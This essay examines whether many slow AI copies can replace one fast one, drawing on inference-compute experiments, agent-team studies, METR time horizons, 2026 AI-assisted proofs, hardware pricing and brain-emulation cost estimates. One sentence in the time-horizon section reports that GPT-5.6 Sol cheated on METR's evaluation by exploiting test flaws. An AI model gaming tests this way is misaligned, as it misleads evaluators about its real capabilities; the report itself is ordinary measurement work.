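Liu and colleagues note that their claims are about the hardest cases. A parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. The definition of a serial problem also allows shortcuts of a fixed size, which could offset a tenfold slowdown, because it concerns only how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For example, a cell in Rule 110 depends on 21 cells in the row ten steps earlier, and 21 cells can form only about two million patterns. Someone with enough memory could work out the result for every pattern once, store the results in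 a table, and then move down ten rows with each lookup. Reaching row 1,000,000 would still take 100,000 lookups, one after another, so the problem is still serial. But if a lookup takes no longer than one update, the extra memory makes up for a tenfold slowdown. The theory gives good reason to doubt that copies can replace time without limit, but finding out whether they can make up for a factor of ten on ordinary work takes experiments.

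### One long run or ten short ones

The most detailed experiment comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports how models' scores change with the compute they use while working. The main experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Both companies have released stronger models since.

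The models worked on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run's text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's summary of it. A model could submit new answers up to 999 times. It attempted each task ten times. In five runs it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that the answer had been saved.

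Longer runs helped a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, added 11.7 percentage points on average. Raising it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, added an average of 11.9 points. Gains on both varied widely between models. The gain was only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.3 on HealthBench, though the first two already had generous limits. In the institute's earlier results on 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

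To compare longer runs with more copies, the researchers kept the total budget fixed and split it among one, two, five or ten independent runs. With 10 million tokens, for example, either one run gets them all or ten runs get a million each. This is similar to choosing between one copy in real time and ten copies at one-tenth speed, all running for the same length of time, since each slow copy does a tenth as much thinking. The score for a single run is called pass@1, and the score for ten is pass@10. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the six models solved with the largest budget.

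| Benchmark | Tasks | Total tokens | One long run (pass@1) | Ten short runs (pass@10) | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100 medical conversations | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
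| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software tasks | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 mathematics problems | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Ten short runs did much better than a single long run on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, where the model writes and runs code and has to build on its earlier work, the short runs pulled ahead only when each had between half a million and 3 million tokens. With smaller budgets, the long run did better. On FrontierMath, even the short runs' final advantage of 2.8 points is only a third of one problem. By this measure, ten slow copies can match one fast copy on work with many steps only if the deadline is generous.

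Pass@10 also overstates the benefit of copies, because it counts a task as solved if any one of the ten runs gets it right. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of finding the right answer, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 per cent, but a user who can't tell which answer is right and picks one at random is still right only 10 per cent of the time. Code comes with tests and a computer can check a formal proof, so in those cases the user can find the right answer. Copies seemed to help most on the medical advice and expert question benchmarks, where a real user would find it hardest to pick the right answer. In the experiment, another AI model marked those answers against a key or a doctor's criteria, but users have no such check outside the laboratory.

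Single runs benefit from a similar rule, which counts a run as successful if any of its submissions is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission from the runs without feedback, most scores fell. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting only one submission did not change how long runs compared with short ones.

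Newer models gained less from having their budget split into ten short runs. This held on all five benchmarks, most clearly on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench too. With only six models, none of these trends is statistically reliable by itself. Newer models may also have gained less partly because they solve more tasks in a single run and so have less room to improve, but that can't explain why splitting the budget made some of them worse. Newer models also reached higher scores with large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. If the pattern holds, time to think becomes more valuable relative to copies as models improve, which makes ten slow minds a worse substitute for one fast one.

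### Teams of agents

The ten runs in that experiment never communicated with each other. Copies that can share findings might do better, or they might waste their budget communicating.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams under fixed computing budgets and found that teams did better on some tasks and worse on others. Teams did best on structured financial reasoning, with one agent coordinating the others. On web navigation, where agents could explore different paths at once, a team without a central coordinator scored 9.2 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks whose steps constrain one another, every type of team did worse, by between 39 and 70 per cent. The paper attributes these losses to coordination, which uses up the budget and breaks the reasoning into fragments.

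Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45 per cent of the time, because there was little left to gain and coordination still used resources. Today's agents are above 45 per cent on many more tasks than the agents of 2025 were. By that rule, teams should now help less with ordinary work and be useful mainly for problems that a single agent usually fails. The threshold may have moved, though, since newer models may also be better at working together.

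*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) varied the number of agents on a team and measured how efficiently the team used its tokens. Efficiency didn't change in proportion to the number of agents, and unstructured conversation between agents made larger teams less efficient. A fixed structure for coordination reduced this loss. This fits Trammell's view that better tools for dividing work raise the number of copies an owner can use. However, neither study measures the parallel exponent λ, and the percentage of tasks solved can't simply be converted into an amount of output.

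### How long a task an agent can finish

The case for slower machines depends on their working through nights and weekends, but the extra hours help only if the machine can keep working competently. The AI-testing nonprofit METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR first records how long human experts take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of two hours has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The two hours refer to the expert's time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI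 Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies could share the problems. METR's typical long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. The horizon therefore measures performance on work that copies can't easily divide.

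Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR's latest update, published in November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

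The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make any one horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same software, so its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

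AI systems' success doesn't fall steadily as tasks get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises with length again beyond 30 minutes. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

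Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in how reliably GPT-5 completes them. On tasks that take an expert 1.5 to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More copies would have helped mainly with the last group. If someone had run many copies of GPT-5 on each task and could recognize a success, the share of tasks solved would have risen from about half to roughly two-thirds, but no further.

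Failed attempts delay a slow machine more than a fast one. At one-tenth of human speed, an agent that never stops needs nearly 17 days to do a task that takes a person a 40-hour week. If it has an even chance of success, its owner waits 17 days to find out whether it succeeded, and then may have to start again. Running two copies at once would shorten the wait, but not on tasks that the model always fails.

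All of these tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which AI did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses extrapolated horizons, and METR (2026) has warned that its 80 per cent horizons are not measured fully independently of its 50 per cent ones. These limitations are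 unlikely to explain such a large gap, which suggests that the horizon for messy work inside a company is closer to hours than to weeks.

An agent can also stop making progress long before its time is up. In the AI Security Institute's experiment, the software ended a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models got no feedback, this ended 94 per cent of runs on FrontierMath, 92 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and all of those on HealthBench. The remaining runs used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs lasted until the tokens ran out, perhaps because the model could keep trying commands and seeing what they did. Feedback also made long runs more useful on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25.2 points if the model was told when it was wrong and 9.3 if it wasn't.

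### The runs behind the 2026 proofs

The best-known results of AI systems working for days on one problem are mathematical proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The problem had been open for about 90 years.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof, which was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. Checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours. Earlier, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.

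If all 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about a century for one agent. The true figure is lower because OpenAI moved many of them from other problems partway through. The smaller project used at most 5,000 agent-hours, about seven months for one agent. So the larger project used up to 176 times as much agent time but less than twice as much elapsed time.

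This is the most impressive evidence so far that large numbers of copies can do useful work together. It doesn't conflict with the results on teams, because a single agent had very little chance of solving this problem, different groups could try different approaches, and a computer could check whether a proof was right. OpenAI didn't repeat the run with 1,000 agents, so we don't know how many of the 10,000 were needed.

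The 88-hour run is also poor evidence of how long one agent can keep going, because it involved many agents, with people and software correcting their course. OpenAI had some groups try to prove the statement and others try to disprove it. It moved agents to the problem after the related result made it look promising, and used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. It also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run.

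If every agent had thought ten times more slowly, with nothing else changed, the proof would have taken about 37 days. That would still have been fast for a problem unsolved since the 1930s. But OpenAI had started the project after hearing that others had solved two problems of this importance, and in a race the extra month could have decided who was first. Using ten times as many agents to make up for the slower speed would have required 100,000 of them, each able to write about 1.3 million tokens in the time available instead of 13 million. Judging by the evidence from FrontierMath, runs that short might have been too shallow to make progress.

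The cost limits how often anyone can do this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put it in the millions of dollars. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at its public prices for GPT-6 Astra.

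Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the line of attack and guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November. Those six weeks cover the work of both, including time Alpöge spent reading and thinking.

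The written proof may be better evidence about copies. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Even spread over the whole six weeks, that is nearly five lines a second, day and night, so it was probably the work of many copies. Formal proofs suit them well because, once someone has stated the intermediate results, different copies can prove them separately and the computer can reject any incorrect proofs.

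### How far this applies to a brain-equivalent model

Some of this evidence would apply to any mind. Liu and colleagues' theory is about problems, so a problem that needs a million sequential steps needs them whether a language model, an emulation or a person does the work. The trouble with pass@10 is just as general, since ten slow copies of a brilliant doctor may give ten different diagnoses, and somebody still has to choose one.

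The results on endurance are much harder to apply to a brain emulation, because present systems learn and remember differently from brains. Most have fixed parameters, so their information about the current job is in their input text, and they rely on a summary when that text gets too long. A brain-equivalent model has to learn from its work and match people on both long and short tasks. Today's time horizons therefore show how far current AI is from meeting that condition, rather than how long an emulation could work before it went wrong.

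Ten runs of a language model vary because the software picks each token partly at random. Ten copies of a brain-equivalent model, such as an emulated mathematician, might start out more alike, but after months of different experiences they could differ much more than ten runs of a model with fixed parameters.

Present agents also have almost the opposite strengths to the machine in the original argument. They finish most of the tasks they can do faster than a person would, but fail at many that take a person weeks. The slow brain-equivalent model would take longer than a person on every task but could finish them all. No current system combines human range with one-tenth of human speed, so experiments can only test parts of the argument separately. The most useful experiment is probably the comparison between one long run and ten short ones, which keeps the model and the total compute the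 same. On work with many steps, the short runs have little or no advantage, even when the scoring favours them.

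## What hardware allows, and what speed costs

The throughput formula treats one copy running in real time and ten copies running at one-tenth speed as equal uses of a computer. On real hardware they are rarely equal. Slow copies have an advantage because a chip usually does more total work when it serves many users slowly, but each slow copy can take up as much memory as a fast one. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of model.

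### Clock rates and thinking speed

Synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while the clock in a graphics processor ticks about a billion times a second. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil argues that nothing useful happens in a single tick, so this gap doesn't mean that machines think millions of times faster than brains, as some people conclude. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from the fastest shared store of data takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next fastest takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's work, takes about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

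A language model has to do many multiplications in order, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Erdil assumes 100 layers with two multiplications each:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, the model produces 50 tokens a second, which he describes as not far from human reading speed. Each token takes about 28 million clock cycles. The chip can work on many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single request, because the model must finish each token before starting the next.

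The figure of 100 microseconds applies when the owner wants to keep the chip busy. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second but leaves most of the chip idle. Erdil's 50 tokens a second is therefore closer to an economical speed than to a physical limit.

Several commenters objected to Erdil's conclusion that AI models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. One calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a human developer usually writes. Erdil agreed that models write quickly, perhaps 20 times as fast as a good typist, but replied that the quality of the thinking also matters. By speed alone, GPT-3.5 would rank above the more capable GPT-4, and a calculator would rank above both. Another commenter suggested comparing times only on the harder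 tasks that both a person and a model can do, and estimated that 2024 models were 10 to 100 times faster on these. This seems the fairest test, and it would work especially well for a brain-equivalent model, which can do all the tasks a person can.

Other objections concerned future hardware. An AI chip engineer imagined giving each of the 175 billion connections in a network its own multiplying circuit. That would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, but each layer could run about a million times faster than the brain's equivalent. Erdil doubted this, calculating that a single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer answered that a real design would link thousands of smaller chips with optical fibre, but conceded that nobody would build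 one for this purpose, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more from the same silicon and power.

### How fast models run in 2026

Standard services still run at about the speed Erdil calculated. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *Ultrafast mode preview* describes a faster service for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that reaches 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54.

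The faster service runs on Cerebras chips. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that a graphics processor spends much of its time moving a large model's parameters from memory to the circuits that use them, and must repeat this for every token. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer of silicon, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip. The model's layers are spread over several wafers, so the parameters stay where they are.

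Ordinary graphics processors have become faster too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can generate tokens up to eight times faster than standard on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI achieved part of this gain by using its own models to improve the software.

Generating tokens faster speeds up the whole job by a smaller factor. When Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office and professional work, the fast service finished 5.6 times sooner than the standard one. If it generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12 per cent of the original time went on something else, probably running code and other tools. Those steps would limit the speedup to about nine times even if the model generated tokens instantly. Cerebras has an interest in reporting a large speedup, so 5.6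 is unlikely to be an underestimate.

### Serving many users at once

Moving the parameters takes the same time whether the chip uses them for one request or for a hundred. Companies therefore collect requests from many users and process them together, which engineers call batching. Batching raises the chip's throughput but makes each user wait while the chip does the arithmetic for everyone else's requests.

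An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose moving the parameters takes 10 milliseconds per token and each user adds 0.1 milliseconds of arithmetic. Then

time per token = 10 + 0.1 × number of users, in milliseconds

| Users at once | Time per token | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 11 ms | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
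| 1,000 | 110 ms | 9 | 9,091 |

Going from 10 users to 100 slows each user by less than half and raises the total work done more than fivefold. Going from 100 to 1,000 slows each user by a factor of 5.5 but doesn't even double the total, because at 100 users the chip already spends half its time on arithmetic. A moderate loss of speed therefore allows much more total work, but slowing each user further adds relatively little. The example leaves out the memory that each user's own text occupies, which in practice limits the number of users sooner.

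Batching also weakens an earlier objection to slow copies, that ten of them need ten times the memory of one. Ten copies of a language model can share one set of parameters, because the parameters don't change while the model works. But if a brain-equivalent model learned on the job, its copies' parameters would diverge, and the owner would have to store and move a separate set for each copy, or at least a record of its changes.

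### What buyers pay for each doubling

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds, so their prices give a rough idea of what speed is worth. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens at standard speed, $100 in fast mode and $300 in the Ultrafast mode that Harris describes. Fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic also charges double for up to 2.5 times the speed.

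To compare services with different speeds, we can work out how much each doubling of speed multiplies the price of a token:

multiplier per doubling = (price ratio)^(1 ÷ log₂(speed ratio))

For example, Ultrafast is three doublings faster than standard and costs six times as much, and the cube root of 6 is 1.8.

| Service | Speed (standard = 1) | Price per million output tokens | Price ratio | Multiplier per doubling |
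|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | up to 2.5 | $80, against $40 | 2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | up to 2.5 | $100, against $50 | 2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 | $300, against $50 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast, at launch | 2.5 | $150, against $25 | 6 | 3.9 |

Buyers currently pay 70 to 80 per cent more per token for each doubling of speed, assuming they get the full advertised speed. Their hourly bill rises faster because a faster model also generates more tokens per hour. If GPT-6 Astra generates 50 tokens a second at standard speed, an hour of output costs $9 at that speed and $432 at Ultrafast, or 48 times as much.

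For the same $432, the buyer could run 48 standard copies for an hour. Under the formula output = s × N^λ, the single fast copy does more on a shared project if 48^λ is less than 8, which requires λ to be below 0.54. Fast mode costs five times as much per hour as standard mode, and it is the better purchase if λ is below 0.57. Both thresholds fall within the range of 0.2 to 0.7 that economists and forecasters have suggested for λ, so at today's prices neither choice is clearly better.

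These prices depend partly on what speed costs to supply, so they don't directly measure what it is worth. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a page from a cloud company that resells access to AI models, says that fast mode devotes more compute to each request. When Anthropic launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported a price of six times the standard rate for the same gain in speed that now costs twice the standard rate. Customers are unlikely to value speed that much less than they did then, so the fall probably reflects cheaper supply or more competition. OpenAI plans to raise the price of Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Astra from three times the standard rate to six on 1 March 2027, for what appears to be the same service.

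The prices do show that some customers value speed at least this highly, though mainly for work where a person is waiting. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging, quick rounds of code changes and tight deadlines, and standard mode for long tasks the model does by itself. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher who likes the Cerebras service because a task that used to take a couple of minutes now finishes before there is time to switch to something else. These examples are weak evidence about whether a firm would pay extra to finish a month-long project in a week.

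Prices for slower service are more relevant to a machine at one-tenth speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* prices batch processing, for jobs that can wait, at half the standard rate. For some other models, OpenAI gives 30 per cent off requests that can take up to two hours and 40 per cent off those that can take up to eight. If prices fell with speed as quickly as they rise with it, a tenfold slowdown would cut the price by more than 80 per cent. The comparison is loose, since these customers accept a delay rather than slower thinking. But the smaller discounts fit the batching example, in which a provider saves less and less by making users wait longer.

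### Memory and the slowest useful speed

Hanson had a similar limit in mind when he asked how slowly an emulation could usefully run. Since slowing a copy down saves processing but not memory,

cost per hour = memory cost + speed × processing cost in real time

Suppose memory costs $1 an hour and processing costs $9 an hour when the copy runs in real time. Slowing the copy to one-tenth speed cuts the total from $10 an hour to $1.90. Slowing it another tenfold cuts the total only to $1.09, although the copy now does a tenth as much thinking. The amount of thinking it does in an hour in real time therefore costs $10 at that speed, $19 at one-tenth speed and $109 at one-hundredth.

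Hanson reasoned that slowing down stops being worthwhile at about the speed where memory and processing cost the same, which in this example is one-ninth of real time. According to AI Impacts, he used rough figures for the brain's memory and computing capacity to estimate that the slowest emulations would run at about one ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. The estimate is extremely uncertain, ranging from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed. If the speed at which the two costs are equal falls anywhere in that range, processing accounts for nearly all the cost of a real-time copy, so slowing the copy tenfold would save almost 90 per cent.

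### Simulations of the brain so far

In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network of 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It took 27 processors 50 days, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time. At that rate, simulating an eight-hour working day would take nearly 4,000 years. Izhikevich estimated that nobody would manage a real-time simulation before 2016.

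| Year | Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Clock time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Izhikevich | 100 billion | 27 processors | 50 days |
| 2007 | IBM and the University of Nevada | 8 million | Blue Gene supercomputer | 10 seconds |
| 2007 | IBM, later the same year | 16 million | Supercomputer | 53 seconds |
| 2013 | Japanese and German researchers | 1.73 billion | 82,944 processors of the K computer | 40 minutes |
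| 2024 | Human-scale network of simplified neurons | 86 billion | 14,000 graphics processors | about 2 minutes |

The 2024 simulation was about 36,000 times faster than Izhikevich's, but most of the improvement came from using more hardware. His run took 1,350 processor-days for each simulated second, and the 2024 run took about 19. Each processor in the 2024 run therefore did about 70 times as much in the same time, and the run used about 500 times as many processors. The comparison is rough because the two networks differed in more than size.

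None of these simulations was equivalent to a brain. They produced patterns of firing, and the 2007 network lacked the structures of a real mouse brain. A machine that ran the 2024 simulation for 40 days would simulate eight hours of activity without doing any of the work a person does in a day.

### What an emulation might cost

A 2026 estimate of the hardware for a human emulation starts from one of the models in Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The model divides each of the brain's 86 billion neurons into five compartments and updates them 10,000 times a second, along with 170 trillion synapses. Running it in the most direct way takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. An H100 reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, and the brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for that, so the estimate uses a speed of about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, the arithmetic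 alone would need about 209,000 H100s, and reading every synapse at every step would need several times as many.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only 1 to 5 times a second, and nothing has happened in over 99.9 per cent of the updates. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it could run the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster. With lower-precision arithmetic, the requirement falls to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, including learning. That is still at least 300 times Carlsmith's best guess for the computing power needed to match what a brain can do.

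Memory then becomes the bottleneck. The emulation needs an estimated 3 to 5 petabytes of data about the synapses and 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. At $2 an hour for each chip, it costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. The same chips could run well over a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

The estimate also puts the top speed at about five times real time. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. In real time, it has 100 microseconds for each step. At five times real time it has 20, which leaves 9 for exchanging signals with the other chips. At ten times real time it has 10, which is too short even for the update. At a hundred times real time it would have one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network.

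Some of these assumptions look optimistic:

- **Memory.** An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill about 38,000 to 63,000 of them. The lower part of the range of 10,000 to 40,000 works only if engineers can compress the data or leave out many synapses.
- **Efficiency.** The 11 microseconds assume that every chip runs at its theoretical peak. At half of that, the update takes about 23 microseconds, and five times real time is out of reach with 20,000 chips. A larger fleet would help, since each chip would have fewer neurons to update.
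- **Communication.** Nobody has published a test of the spike-by-spike method on anything like this many chips.

To run in real time on 20,000 chips, an emulation would have to get about 84 times as much speed from each chip as the 2024 simulation did, while simulating more detailed neurons. The spike-by-spike method might provide much of that speedup, and newer chips are faster and have more memory. Without such improvements, an emulation on 20,000 chips would run at about 1.2 per cent of human speed, and the hourly price would buy about 43 seconds of thought.

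### Running an emulation slowly

If the estimate is roughly right, a slow emulation saves almost nothing. The owner needs all 20,000 chips to hold the synapses, and pays $40,000 an hour for them however fast the emulation runs. The cost of an hour's thinking then depends entirely on speed:

| Speed | Cost of one hour's thinking | Time to do a 40-hour week's work | Cost of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
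| 5 times real time | $8,000 | 8 hours | $320,000 |
| Real time | $40,000 | 40 hours | $1.6 million |
| 24% of real time | $167,000 | 1 week | $6.7 million |
| 10% of real time | $400,000 | 2.4 weeks | $16 million |

A machine that never rests can match a full-time employee while running at 24 per cent of human speed. On this hardware, however, that would cost 21 times as much as running the emulation at full speed for eight hours and then renting the chips to somebody else.

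This is nearly the opposite of Hanson's conclusion. Graphics processors come with memory and processing power in a fixed proportion, so an owner who needs the memory must also pay for the processing. Someone who planned to run an emulation slowly could choose different hardware. At one-tenth speed, the machine reads each synapse only a tenth as often, so slower and much cheaper memory might be enough. No one has designed such a machine, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

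The memory limit also means that an emulation with a tenth of the chips it needs could run at far less than a tenth of full speed, or fail to run at all. With 2,000 chips instead of 20,000, only a tenth of the emulation's data would fit in memory. The rest would sit in slower storage, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting for it. A more compact brain-equivalent model might fit on a few chips and avoid the problem.

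## How definitions of human-level AI treat speed and cost

Definitions of human-level AI set different conditions on a machine's speed, its price and the number of copies that can run. An emulation that runs in real time for $40,000 an hour could do any thinking a person can do, but almost no employer could afford it, so some definitions would count it as human-level and others would not.

The definitions are easier to compare using a hypothetical machine that runs a brain-equivalent model at one-fifth of human speed, the speed in Byrnes's forecast. It operates around the clock and costs $50 an hour. To keep differences in skill out of the comparison, the example assumes that the model is as good as the best people in every field if given five times as long.

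The $50 hourly price is misleading because the machine takes five hours to do one hour of thinking, so an hour of thinking costs $250. Running nonstop for a week, the machine does 33.6 hours of thinking for $8,400, while a person paid $100 an hour does 40 hours of work for $4,000. On cost alone, it makes sense to replace only people who cost more than $250 an hour.

### Any cost or human cost

AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguishes two common meanings of "human-level AI": AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost and speed, and AI that could replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. The one-fifth-speed machine meets the first definition, but for most jobs it doesn't meet the second, since few people earn $250 an hour and many jobs need quick answers. It might still replace an expensive lawyer who writes opinions with generous deadlines.

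AI Impacts recommends the any-cost meaning for questions about how people will react to human-level AI and whether such an AI might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. It recommends the human-cost meaning for questions about the labour market, very fast economic growth, and an intelligence explosion that starts from ordinary AI development.

AI Impacts thought it hard to infer anything useful about the delay between the two. It observed that few computer applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests that the price of a human-level AI would soon fall far enough. But some applications cost much more, and an early system might also be much slower than a person.

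Recent AI has mostly skipped this stage. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated from METR's tests that AI agents were about five times faster than people on average, and about 30 times cheaper on the median task. When today's systems can do a task, they usually do it for less than a person would charge. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may be an exception because it cost millions of dollars, but nobody knows what a human proof would have cost.

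The 2016 and 2022 Expert Surveys on Progress in AI, which collected forecasts from AI researchers, used a stricter definition that AI Impacts reproduces. It requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to set aside tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

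The one-fifth-speed machine fails this test. Because the definition covers every task, a machine must cost less than even the cheapest workers. If somebody answers customers' emails for $10 an hour, this machine costs 25 times as much. The definition sets no explicit speed requirement, but a machine that answers the telephone too slowly has not done the task. Where there is no deadline, "better" could mean faster or only higher in quality, so two respondents who expect the same machines could give different dates.

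### Whose time the definition limits

In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A one-hour AGI, for example, beats experts who have an hour. The time limit applies to the human. If the one-fifth-speed machine has no time limit, it is a t-AGI for every t up to the length of a career.

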